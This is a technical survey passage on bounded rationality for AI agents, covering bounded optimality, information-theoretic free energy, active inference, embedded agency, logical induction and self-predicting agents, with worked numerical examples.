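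Most of the gain from more passes seems to come from the policies that the network can represent. More passes might also help the agent explore better and collect more useful data. To separate the two effects, a second agent was trained on data that a one-pass agent had collected in two of the box tasks. The second agent did far better with five passes than with one, even though the agent that collected the data did badly.

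They also measured how much reward a five-pass agent loses if it uses only one pass per decision for a while. The loss was greatest in the first half of an episode and fell towards zero once most boxes were in place. An agent that varied N could save computation on the easy decisions, but theirs uses the same N in every state. They didn't test transformers, the design behind current language models, and their theorems cover only limits on time, not memory.

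### Who finds the program

The main objection to bounded optimality is that finding the best program may be harder than the agent's own task. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, accepts the goal but says designers will typically be unable to reach it because the design problem is intractable. He doesn't prove this, but Mundhenk's result on small policies supports the claim. If a machine can run only small policies, finding its bounded-optimal program for a known POMDP is the NP^PP-complete problem described earlier. Even the mail sorter can be hard to program. Russell and Subramanian cite a proof by John Binder that if a designer can only look up the deadline probabilities one at a time, any method of finding the best list needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case. Their table avoids this only when the recognisers' total running time is small.

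Comparing programs on sample tasks is much easier than finding the best one, so Das recommends using the best program anyone has found so far. But designers who do this still don't know how much better another program could be.

The choice also depends on which tasks the designer expects. Suppose program A scores 0.9 on routine tasks and 0.4 on unusual ones, while program B scores 0.6 on both. A designer who expects 80 per cent of tasks to be routine will choose A. If only 20 per cent turn out to be routine, A averages 0.5 and B would have been better. The Bayes-optimal policy similarly depends on a prior, but a Bayesian agent can correct a poor prior as evidence comes in, as long as the prior doesn't rule out the truth. A program that fits a small machine may have no room for the behaviour that unexpected tasks require. Das suggests testing programs on problems that are as realistic as possible.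 He also notes that an agent with many tasks may be bounded-optimal overall without being bounded-optimal for any one of them, which makes it hard to tell a sensible compromise from a bad design.

Psychologists who use bounded optimality to explain human behaviour have to guess what machinery the mind has, as well as what tasks it faces. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, points out that many models assume one method of approximate inference and then find the best way to use it. The mental machinery needed for that method could often run several others, including exact inference, so the best use of the assumed method may not be the best program that machinery can run. He also argues that showing why people ought to use a strategy does not explain how they come to have it.

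The usual reply is that evolution, a designer or a training process finds the program in advance, and the agent only has to run it. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examine the version of this reply that relies on evolution. They define evolution's task as finding a way of choosing actions that works well enough on average across a list of situations and stays within a resource limit. They prove that this task is NP-hard when evolution has to choose among designs that trade the quality of decisions against the computation needed to make them. Accepting decisions that are good enough doesn't remove the difficulty. Random mutation doesn't remove it either, if theorists are right that random search cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

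By contrast, an agent that searches exhaustively for the action with the highest expected utility is easy to evolve, because one short program works everywhere, but running that program requires more computation than the agent has. Programs that are easier for the agent to run are harder for evolution to find. NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all possible worlds, and evolution took place in only one, so this difficulty doesn't show that evolution failed. Rich and colleagues suggest that our world may be "friendly", meaning that it tends to present solvable problems, but they say that this is not yet an explanation.

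Russell and Subramanian prove a guarantee for training in a simple case. Suppose a learning algorithm produces one recogniser for each running time, each within 0.02 of the best possible accuracy for that time, and estimates each one's accuracy to within 0.01. The list built from these recognisers then scores within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the bounded-optimal program. However, the algorithm has to find a nearly optimal recogniser for every running time, which researchers have proved possible only for some types of program. The algorithm also runs outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian say an agent that keeps learning with a small program may never settle on one best design, because it has to keep rewriting itself.

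Training in general has no such guarantee, and it can miss a much better program. In Ghugare and colleagues' experiments, the recurrent network solved 72 per cent of the 4 × 5 lights puzzles it trained on. Linear algebra solves every solvable puzzle in a few thousand simple operations, far fewer than the network performs in ten passes.

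## The view that deliberation is an information cost

Another view measures deliberation by how far it moves the agent's choice probabilities. Unlike bounded optimality, it doesn't require a description of the agent's machine or the programs it can run. By this measure, an agent that starts out equally likely to pick any of a thousand plans and ends up certain to pick one has deliberated a lot. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) sets out this view in full. Ortega and Braun had earlier derived the Bayesian control rule from a divergence of the same kind.

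### Deliberation that stops without warning

Ortega and colleagues conclude from the regress described earlier that no agent can fully account for its own deliberation. An agent may still use metareasoning where it helps, but they reject it as a definition of what a limited agent should do.

In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) model an agent that looks for the best plan until it runs out of resources, at a moment it cannot foresee. Nature secretly picks one penalty from a list of possible penalties on plans. The agent maximizes utility minus penalty for each penalty in turn, and has to act when it reaches the one nature picked. This is an anytime algorithm with an unknown deadline. To an observer, the agent seems to have traded reward against the effort of thinking, although it never considered that effort. Ortega and Lee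 regard this as the fundamental difference between their model and Russell's metareasoning.

The model leaves out the decision about when to stop deliberating, which some agents need to make. If the slow machine in the earlier example kept thinking until something interrupted it, it would act at the right time only by luck.

### From random search to a logarithm

To find the information cost the observer would infer, Ortega and colleagues treat deliberation as random search. The agent draws plans at random until one falls in a target set. If each draw has probability p of falling in the set, the agent needs 1/p draws on average.

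They then require three things of a cost of search. It depends only on p, and continuously. It falls as p rises. And if the agent narrows the search in stages, the costs of the stages add up to the cost of the whole search. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions:

cost = −(1/α) · ln p = (1/α) · ln(expected number of draws)

where α is a positive constant.

Additivity is the most questionable condition. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is good enough. Searching for it directly takes 1,000 draws on average. If the agent can first find the right tenth of the plans and then search within it, the two stages take 10 and 100 draws, or 110 in total. The natural logarithms of 10 and 100 add up to that of 1,000 (2.3 + 4.6 = 6.9), so the formula gives the same result for both searches. It leaves out the draws an agent can save by organizing its search well.

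### The free energy

Let Q(x) be the probability that the agent would choose option x before deliberating, and P(x) the probability afterwards. Ortega and colleagues show that the cost of the search that turns Q into P has two parts. One is the average cost of hitting the target within the option chosen. The other is the relative entropy between P and Q, divided by α. They define an option's utility U(x) as minus its own search cost, plus a constant. Minimizing the cost of the search then means maximizing the *free energy*:

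F[P] = Σₓ P(x) · U(x) − (1/α) · Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The first term is expected utility, and the sum in the second is the information cost. The name comes from physics, where a similar formula balances energy against disorder. The parameter α, called the *inverse temperature*, sets the exchange rate between information and reward. When α is high, a small gain in reward is enough to justify more deliberation.

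Defining utility by how easy an option is to find reverses the usual order, in which an agent first has preferences and then searches. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, instead take utility as given and derive the same formula by maximizing expected utility under a limit on information cost.

The probabilities that maximize the free energy are

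P(x) = Q(x) · exp(α · U(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all options. Suppose three plans are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the agent initially has no preference among them, and α = 2. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the agent chooses the plans with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

| Behaviour | Expected utility | Information cost (nats) | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
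| Follow the exponential solution | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Always choose the best plan | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.45 |

A *nat* is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The agent would choose the best plan more than 99 per cent of the time with α = 10, and would keep its prior with α = 0.

The solution is random even though one plan is clearly best. Ortega and Lee explain this by proving that maximizing the free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary. The adversary sees the agent's probabilities and subtracts an amount from the value of each option, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the amounts it subtracts. It subtracts most from the options whose probability the agent has raised most above the prior. At the solution, all the options are worth the same after these subtractions, so the agent gains nothing by favouring one of them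 further.

An agent that is interrupted only approximates this solution. Suppose it has time to draw two of the three plans at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the better one. It then chooses the best, second-best and worst plans with probabilities 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, for an expected utility of 0.722 and an information cost of 0.16 nats. The exponential solution with the same information cost has an expected utility of 0.727. The free energy is therefore better understood as a limit on what an agent can achieve than as a description of every interrupted agent. Gottwald and Braun use it this way when they plot the highest expected utility that any decision process can reach at each information cost.

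### Drawing plans until one is good enough

An agent can follow the exponential solution without calculating Z or comparing all the options. It uses *rejection sampling*:

1. Draw an option x from the prior Q.
2. Accept it with probability exp(α · (U(x) − U\*)), where U\* is at least the highest utility available.
3. If it fails, draw again.

In the three-plan example with U\* = 1, the agent accepts the plans with probabilities 1, 0.37 and 0.14. It needs two draws on average, and it ends up with each plan with exactly the probability given by the formula. Many processors can draw at once, and the agent can use any plan that one of them accepts. An opponent can't slow the agent down by putting the good plans at the end of the list, because the agent draws in random order.

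Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a million policies. They spaced a million points evenly between 0 and 1, squared them, and assigned the results to the policies at random as utilities. The prior was uniform and U\* was 1. Expected utility rose ever more slowly as α increased, while the number of policies inspected rose roughly in proportion to α. The formulas give these averages:

| α | Policies inspected | Expected utility |
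|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 0.893 |
| 100 | 199 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 1,999 | 0.999 |

The figures would be practically the same for a billion policies with the same spread of utilities, because they depend on the share of policies that are good.

The hardness results still apply, because good policies can be extremely rare. If one policy in a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, an agent needs about 500,000 draws to end up with the good one half the time. A planning problem built from a logic formula with 100 variables may have one perfect plan among 2¹⁰⁰.

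The agent also has to choose U\* without knowing the highest utility, which planning is partly meant to find. If U\* is below the maximum, the sampler gives the wrong probabilities, while a value above the maximum keeps them right but makes the search take longer. With α = 10, setting U\* too high by 0.5 multiplies the number of draws by about 150.

### Planning several steps ahead

Ortega and colleagues extend the free energy to decision trees by giving each node its own inverse temperature. Let s be the history so far and x the next action or observation, with reward R(x | s). The value of a node is then

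F(s) = (1/α(s)) · ln Σₓ Q(x | s) · exp( α(s) · [ R(x | s) + F(sx) ] )

As α(s) grows without limit, this becomes the maximum over x, and as α(s) approaches 0, it becomes the average under Q. Expectimax is therefore the limiting case where the inverse temperature α(s) is infinite at the agent's nodes and zero at the environment's nodes. As α(s) approaches negative infinity, the result is the minimum, which suits a node where an opponent moves.

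Suppose the workshop manager has α = 0.5 and a uniform prior at each of her choices, while the environment's nodes are plain averages. Her decision is then worth 6.1 instead of 7.4 after a pass, and −1.4 instead of 0 after a fail. This reduces the value of testing from 4.1 to 2.7. She tests with probability 0.60, runs the job at once with probability 0.25 and walks away with probability 0.15. With α = 5, testing is worth 4.0 and she almost always tests. A limited agent thus places less value on information, because using it will take more deliberation.

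In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) add unknown dynamics. The parameter α again limits deliberation, and a second parameter, β, describes how far the agent trusts its beliefs about the environment. When β is zero, the agent accepts its beliefs as they are. When β is positive, it leans towards the favourable possibilities, and when β is negative, towards the unfavourable ones. They prove that a version of the Bellman recursion converges to the solution.

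The earlier slot machine's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A pull is worth 0.50 with β = 0, 0.58 with β = 2, and 0.42 with β = −2. The agent with β = 2 therefore prefers this machine to the one known to pay with probability 0.55.

This optimism leads the agent to explore, but not for the Bayes-optimal reason. The agent updates its beliefs as data arrive but doesn't plan for those updates, because its values depend only on the environment's state, not on what it will believe later. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that β = 0 with unlimited deliberation gives a Bayesian planner, but with β = 0 their agent would pull the known machine twice, like the agent that treats its current averages as the truth.

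### Active inference

*Active inference* is a theory of the brain, associated mainly with Karl Friston, that also uses a free energy. The agent expresses its goals as probabilities, treating the observations it wants as the ones it expects. It scores each sequence of actions by its *expected free energy*, which is lower if the sequence should bring the preferred observations or reveal more about the hidden state. It chooses a sequence with probability proportional to exp(−score).

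The exponential has the same form as Ortega and colleagues' solution, but the divergence in their theory is between the agent's choices before and after deliberation. In active inference, the divergence is between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers, so it doesn't measure the effort of planning. Gottwald and Braun also describe the connection between the two theories as formal and say that their interpretations differ.

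Planning with active inference also takes a lot of computation. Rangarajan and Rao (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With four possible actions at each of 25 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences to score.

A fixed sequence also can't respond to what the agent learns on the way. Suppose the workshop manager counts each nat of information as worth one unit of reward. Running the job at once has an expected reward of 1 and reveals the machine's condition, a gain of 0.61 nats, so it scores 1.61. Testing and then running the job whatever the result has an expected reward of 0. The test adds 0.24 nats and the job again counts for 0.61, so this sequence scores 0.85. She therefore runs the job at once, although testing and acting on the result is worth 4.1. She would test first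 only if a nat were worth more than about 4 units of reward. Rangarajan and Rao mention a recursive version that works in the space of beliefs and can take later observations into account, but it brings back the computation needed to plan over beliefs.

They avoid both the sequences and the recursion with a *successor representation*. This is a table M whose entry M(s, s′) is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit state s′ after starting in s. The agent learns it by exploring at random. It can then score any state by adding up the one-step expected free energies of all the states, each weighted by the expected number of visits:

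score of s = Σ M(s, s′) · G(s′)

The table for a grid of 81 squares has 6,561 entries, however far ahead the agent looks. If the goal moves, only G changes, so the agent can reuse M.

To shorten the search further, Rangarajan and Rao group squares with similar rows in M into a few regions. The agent learns a routine for getting from each region to its neighbours, plans a route between regions, and plans individual steps only inside the region that contains the goal.

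They compared this method with a flat version that uses M without regions. On a 9 × 9 grid with a winding path, the agent with four regions reached the goal consistently after about 750 training episodes, and the flat agent needed about ten times as many. After 1,200 episodes, the flat agent still failed whenever the goal was 25 or more steps away. In a grid with four rooms, both agents adjusted at once when the goal moved, while an agent using Q-learning had to retrain. Q-learning is a standard method that learns the value of each action directly.

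These results support using regions more than they support active inference. In all these tests the agent could see its position, and Rangarajan and Rao note that expected free energy then reduces to expected reward. Neither agent listed action sequences, so the comparison doesn't measure how much computation is saved over the exponential search. Rangarajan and Rao attribute the advantage mainly to the agent learning a small table of regions much faster than a large table of squares. They also had to choose the number of regions in advance.

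Another test had five rooms, one of which gave unreliable readings of the agent's position. The agent took a longer route around that room when the noise was high and the short route through it when the noise was low, which shows the effect of counting uncertainty as a cost. But the agent built its table from single guesses about where it was, so it still did not plan over beliefs. And because M comes from random exploration, the agent values each state as if it would wander at random afterwards, which could make it avoid a safe path beside a trap.

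### Bits and seconds

Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their information cost relates to time and memory, the standard measures of computation. Even in random search, information cost and computation grow at different rates, because each additional bit doubles the number of draws. In other problems, the information cost is unrelated to computation time. For example, Liu's doctor chooses among three treatments after a test whose result can be extremely hard to interpret. Moving from no preference to certainty about one treatment has an information cost of 1.10 nats, however long she takes to interpret the result.

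Evaluating each plan takes up part of the missing time. The simulation with a million policies assumes that the agent can find a policy's utility in a fixed number of steps. In a POMDP, calculating the exact expected reward of even one small policy is PP-complete, so an agent may be unable to evaluate the first policy it draws.

One reply is that the agent can estimate a plan's value by simulating it, as Ortega and colleagues' sampler for decision trees does. But the simulation also takes computation. If an action has inverse temperature α and the environment's response has β, the agent accepts the action only after α/β consecutive successful samples of what follows. (One formula in the paper inverts this ratio, but the pseudocode is correct.) With α = 10 and β = 0.01, the agent needs 1,000 consecutive successes. The number grows without limit as β approaches zero, the value needed for expectimax.

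Gottwald and Braun give a more general reply. They derive the cost from *elementary computations*, each of which moves a little probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. For example, one might change the probabilities of three options from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the prior isn't uniform, they compare options by how far each has risen or fallen relative to the prior. They call any measure that increases with every such step a cost function. Relative entropy is one of many such functions, so their derivation doesn't assume a logarithm.

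Gottwald and Braun then consider an agent that splits a decision into stages. Suppose it must pick one of eight equally likely options. Under a cost based on squared differences from the prior, the total is 7 units if the agent decides in one step, but only 3 if it halves the options three times. Under relative entropy, the total is 3 bits either way. They prove that relative entropy is, up to a constant factor, the only cost that splitting never changes, and that for a broad family of other costs, splitting can lower the total but never raise it. They suggest that relative entropy may be the part of any cost that remains however well the search is organized.

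This makes additivity much easier to defend, since the information cost only has to be a lower bound on the actual cost. But it remains a suggestion, and it leaves open when a cost can be written as relative entropy plus a nonnegative remainder. A lower bound of 1.10 nats is also of very little use to a designer if the diagnosis takes a century.

### One parameter for every resource

Ortega and colleagues assume that a single number, α, can represent every limit on deliberation, including time, memory and energy. But a machine with a large stored table and one that searches quickly may choose equally well on familiar problems and very differently on new ones, so no single α would describe both machines in both situations.

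Gottwald and Braun partly justify the assumption by proving that, if an agent follows the exponential solution, raising α increases its cost under every cost function they allow, not just relative entropy. So α correctly ranks such agents by effort under any of these measures, but it doesn't specify how many seconds or bytes a given α requires.

They also let a designer restrict the choice probabilities that an agent can reach, to reflect how it is built. This could distinguish the stored table from the search. But the designer then has to know which probabilities each machine can reach, which bounded optimality derives from the machine and its programs. Gottwald and Braun note that searching over programs involves far more detail than searching over the choice probabilities those programs produce.

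### Where the prior comes from

An agent's prior can affect its expected utility more than its deliberation does. In the three-plan example, the agent with α = 2 and a uniform prior has an expected utility of 0.79. With the same α, its expected utility is 0.96 if its prior gives the best plan a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. It is 0.39 if the prior gives the best plan 0.01 and divides the rest equally between the other two.

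A uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it depends on how someone lists the options. If the list contains 98 versions of the worthless plan, a uniform prior over all 100 entries reduces the expected utility to 0.08. Ortega and colleagues show that splitting an option makes no difference as long as the probabilities of its versions add up to the original probability. The agent therefore needs to know which entries are versions of the same plan.

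Gottwald and Braun derive the prior from the tasks the agent will face. The best single prior for those tasks is the average of the agent's final choice probabilities across them. Suppose option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0 in 90 per cent of tasks, and the reverse holds in the other 10 per cent. With α = 5 and a uniform prior, the agent has an expected utility of 0.993 and uses an average of 0.65 nats to deliberate. With the best prior, which gives A a probability of about 0.91, it has the same expected utility but uses an average of 0.28 nats. With α = 2, the best prior gives A a probability of 1, and the agent never deliberates.

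They prove that an agent that doesn't know how common each task is should estimate this from past tasks by Bayes' rule. To find the best prior, they compute the choice probabilities in every task under the current prior, average them to get a new prior, and repeat. Each round covers every option in every task. An agent that can't examine all its policies even once can't do this itself, so a designer or a training process has to supply the prior, or at least an approximation to it.

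## The view that the agent's computation is part of the world it models

Every theory so far treats the agent as separate from its world. The workshop manager's model, for example, covers the machine and the test but not the brain she calculates with. In the fifth view, the agent is an *embedded agent*, which means that it is part of the environment it models and its computation is a physical process in that environment.

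*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to contrast an agent outside its world with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may not know which one it is, but he knows what any sequence of button presses would produce in each. AIXI is an agent of this kind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and she is smaller than that world and made of the same material.

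Emmy's size alone undermines the guarantees of Bayesian learning. They assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, but she is too small to hold even one accurate hypothesis about a world that contains her. Suppose she has only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.4 or with probability 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so she becomes more than 99 per cent sure of one false hypothesis, then of the other, again and again. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for either side is typical, which gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one in favour of a false hypothesis.

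An agent's computation also uses resources that it needs for other tasks. When a robot plans, it drains the battery that drives its wheels and fills memory that could have held a better map. The situation may have changed by the time it finishes.

Finally, Emmy does not know what her own calculations will produce until she has done them. This is *logical uncertainty*, which means uncertainty about facts that follow from what she knows but that she has not computed. Demski and Garrabrant list it as an open problem, though at least two formal treatments of it exist.

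### A market in unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. Each day, the reasoner announces prices for a growing list of statements, while a slow but reliable process proves theorems and so settles some of the bets.

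The traders are programs that must choose their trades in time polynomial in n. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if none of these traders exploits the market.

Suppose the reasoner sees a new program every day and always prices the statement "this program outputs an even number" at 0.5, although 90 per cent of these statements are true. A trader that bought one share a day would gain 0.4 a day on average, or 400 over 1,000 days. A logical inductor therefore has to raise the price eventually, even if it never has time to run the programs.

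The prices of a logical inductor converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can write out one theorem a day, the price of each theorem on its own day approaches 1 as the days pass, however long the proofs are. If the program instead writes out claims that more and more remote digits of π are 7s, and those digits look random to every fast program, the price of each claim on its day approaches 0.1. Logical induction thus gives a reason for a probability that Hacking had only permitted.

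A planner could use a logical inductor's probabilities to decide whether to think. In the example of the two machines, thinking is worthwhile for the fast machine if ten steps of computation have more than a 1/6 chance of finding the better plan. A logical inductor that had been given the results of many similar calculations could estimate that chance.

But the algorithm in the 2016 paper is slow. It pools a growing number of traders, caps their losses, and searches by brute force for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. With only 20 statements and prices in hundredths, there are about 10⁴⁰ lists of prices to search.

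A cleverer algorithm could not bring the running time down to a polynomial. If the prices took only polynomial time to compute, a trader could compute the price of the statement "today's price for this statement is below 0.5", then buy if the price was below 0.5 and sell otherwise. It would gain at least 0.5 on every bet. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, it would never risk more than 1, so it would exploit the market.

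There is also no computable bound on how long the prices take to become accurate, so a planner that uses them on a given day cannot tell how far to trust them.

### The best guess in polynomial time

Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, give up the market and define good guesses directly. Let f(x) be the correct answer to problem x, for example 1 if a certain plan reaches its goal and 0 if it does not. Problems of size k come from a known probability distribution. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

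E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k)

where ε(k) is an allowance that shrinks as the problems grow. The estimator does not have to be accurate. It only has to be about as accurate as anything else that runs in polynomial time.

Suppose a fast test identifies 30 per cent of the problems, all of which have the answer 1, and no fast method can do better than a coin toss on the rest. The optimal estimator answers 1 on the first group and 0.5 on the second, so its mean squared error is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. An agent with unlimited time would get every answer right, but 0.5 is the correct degree of belief for a polynomial-time agent on each problem in the second group.

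The definition also rules out any error that a fast test could detect. Suppose a fast test picks out a tenth of the problems, and P is 0.2 too low on average over that tenth. Adding 0.2 to P's answers on those problems reduces the mean squared error by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. If ε(k) is smaller than that, P was not optimal. Optimal estimators therefore behave much like ordinary conditional expectations, with everything a fast program can detect in place of the evidence.

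Unlike a logical inductor, an optimal estimator runs in polynomial time by definition, but finding one is difficult. Kosoy and Appel's general existence proof gives the estimator a short hint for each problem size, and these hints may be impossible to compute.

### From good beliefs to good plans

An agent could use either theory to estimate the value of a plan, but it would still have to choose which plans to evaluate. Suppose exactly one assignment of values satisfies a logic formula with 100 variables. An estimator that outputs "no" for every assignment has a mean squared error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on random assignments. It can hardly be improved by Kosoy and Appel's standard, yet an agent that relied on it would never find the satisfying assignment. Like Suwandi's example of the twenty zeros, this shows that an estimator with a tiny average error can still badly mislead a planner.

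An embedded agent has a further problem, because its own action is one of the facts it can reason about. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent knows that it will take the ten, it assigns probability zero to taking the five. Its expected reward conditional on taking the five is then undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

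An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can do worse. Suppose it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.
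2. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the ten.
4. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent's reasoning system can prove this.
5. By *Löb's theorem*, whenever a system can prove that a proof of S would make S true, it can prove S.

So S has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five. Thinking for longer does not correct the mistake. The agent would have taken the ten if it had too little time to find the proof.

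### When the world runs the agent

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), start from bounded optimality and remove the separation between agent and environment in two stages. In the first, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program and memory. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program the agent actually has. No agent can then do well in every environment, because for any agent, some environment detects its program and never rewards it, while always giving every other agent the full reward.

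They then let the environment do the agent's computing. The agent becomes one region of the world's state, such as one tape of a large Turing machine, and the laws that govern everything else also determine what happens there. Write ρ for the probabilities of what the world does next, h for the contents of the agent's region so far, π for its next contents, u for utility and γ for the weight on the current step. The value of a history is

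V(h) = Σ_π ρ(π | h) · [ γ · u(hπ) + V(hπ) ]

and the best agent is the initial program, of at most l bits, with the highest value. Unlike in expectimax, a single maximization comes at the start and everything after it is an average, because the agent's later decisions are simply part of what the world does. The only free choice belongs to the programmers who write the initial program.

Bounded optimality requires a description of the machine, including its speed. Orseau and Ring don't have to set a time limit, because the world determines how much computation the agent gets. The limit of l bits applies only to the initial program, which may later grow, move to other hardware or be destroyed.

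The theory can therefore describe an agent that changes its own speed. Suppose the slow machine faces a sequence of 100 problems and earns 0.7 on each, for a total of 70. If it instead used the time for the first 20 problems to install a processor that made it as fast as the other machine, it would earn 0.95 on each of the remaining 80, for a total of 76. In Russell and Subramanian's formula the machine is fixed, so a designer could represent this choice only by treating the new processor as a tool in the environment.

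Orseau and Ring illustrate their definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of l cells and receives a reward of 1 for every step on which a particular pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the agent may have to detect and avoid them. The definition gives no method for finding a good square. A 10 × 10 square has about 10³⁰ possible starting patterns, and a designer would have to work out how well each one does in all likely surroundings.

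In Kosoy's proposal, *Turing reinforcement learning*, the agent does part of this search itself. The agent is a small, fast learner with access to a computer. It can run programs as actions and observe their outputs. It does not know in advance what the programs will output, so it forms hypotheses about them, as it would about any other part of its environment, and learns from experience which programs are worth running.

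Suppose the fast machine faces a long series of similar problems and at first treats every success rate for its ten-step calculation as equally likely. Its estimate of the success rate is then 1/2, so it runs the calculation. After five failures in a row, the estimate falls to 1/7, below the threshold of 1/6. A machine that ignored the value of further learning would then stop calculating and use the safe plan.

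Metareasoning needs a probability for each possible result of a computation, and this proposal gives a way to learn them. It also allows regret bounds to apply to the choice of computations. But the learner has to choose programs with little computation, and it may need many problems to learn which programs help. The bounds also assume there are no traps, so they do not cover a robot that misses its only chance to brake while it tries out a useless program.

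### Limits that nobody imposes

Designers usually impose limits on an agent from outside, for example by capping its memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the agent's position inside the world. Their world is a *universal-local environment*, such as the Game of Life. It can carry out any computation, and every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells.

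The agent is a finite group of cells, some for input, some for output and the rest for memory. If its input cells cover everything outside that can affect its memory from one step to the next, the agent is in a POMDP with infinitely many possible states. It then cannot store an exact belief state. Even a belief about ten hidden cells requires 1,024 probabilities, which take up 8,192 cells at eight bits each, so an agent with 100 memory cells could not store them.

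Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity is limited by the size of its memory, so there is behaviour it cannot produce. An agent with ten binary memory cells has 1,024 possible memory states. If its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. This limit is higher for a larger agent, but it is always finite.

They also propose a goal for such an agent, which they call *interactivity*. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Interactivity is

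K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour given past behaviour)

An agent that outputs zeros forever scores about 0 because its future is simple even without its past. One that outputs coin tosses also scores about 0, because its past does not help to predict its future. One that repeats a random block of 1,000 bits scores about 1,000 when the predicted future is one block long.

No program can compute K in general, so their learning algorithm uses prediction errors instead. It compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a copy frozen at the present, and rewards the agent for making the difference large. They prove that the agent's capacity limits this score and that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

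The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because a predictor that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy and so scores zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an embedded agent with an ordinary task must keep learning.

In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and greater depth raised it considerably, but interactivity collapsed in standard nonlinear networks. These results may help show which networks can keep learning, but they aren't evidence about planning because the experiments included no outside world.

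### An agent that predicts its own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to an agent that has beliefs about itself. The agent's hypotheses, called *universes*, predict its own actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent averages over universes as AIXI does over environments, and it updates their weights after each action as well as each observation.

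An agent's own action can therefore be evidence about other agents. Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent believes with probability c that the other player is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise expects it to choose at random. Cooperating then has an expected reward of 3c + 1.5(1 − c), and not cooperating has c + 3(1 − c). The agent should cooperate if c is above 3/7.

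Under the Bayesian control rule, by contrast, an agent does not treat its own actions as evidence about its environment. Such an agent would never cooperate here, since not cooperating gives it a higher reward whatever the other player does. Philosophers have long disagreed about which kind of reasoning is rational. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential kind partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because current AI models also learn conditional probabilities.

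The zero denominator in the five-and-ten problem does not arise if the agent gives every action a positive probability after every history. Including one hypothesis in which actions are completely random is enough to ensure this.

An agent that predicts its own actions can also plan with less computation than expectimax. Meulemans and colleagues' *one-step planner* chooses the best action for the present step only, and assumes that it will then act as it predicts it will. The value of each action is then an average over predicted futures, which the agent can estimate by simulation. With two actions, two observations and a horizon of 20, expectimax covers about 10¹² histories, while simulating a thousand futures for each action takes 40,000 steps.

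The result depends on how well the agent expects to behave. Suppose the workshop manager thinks that after a test she will make the right choice with probability q, whatever the result. Testing is then worth 9.2q − 5.1 to her. This is 4.1, as before, if q = 1, but −0.5 if q = 1/2, in which case she runs the job at once. She should test only if q is above about 0.66. If she starts with a low q and never tests, she never learns that she would have chosen well.

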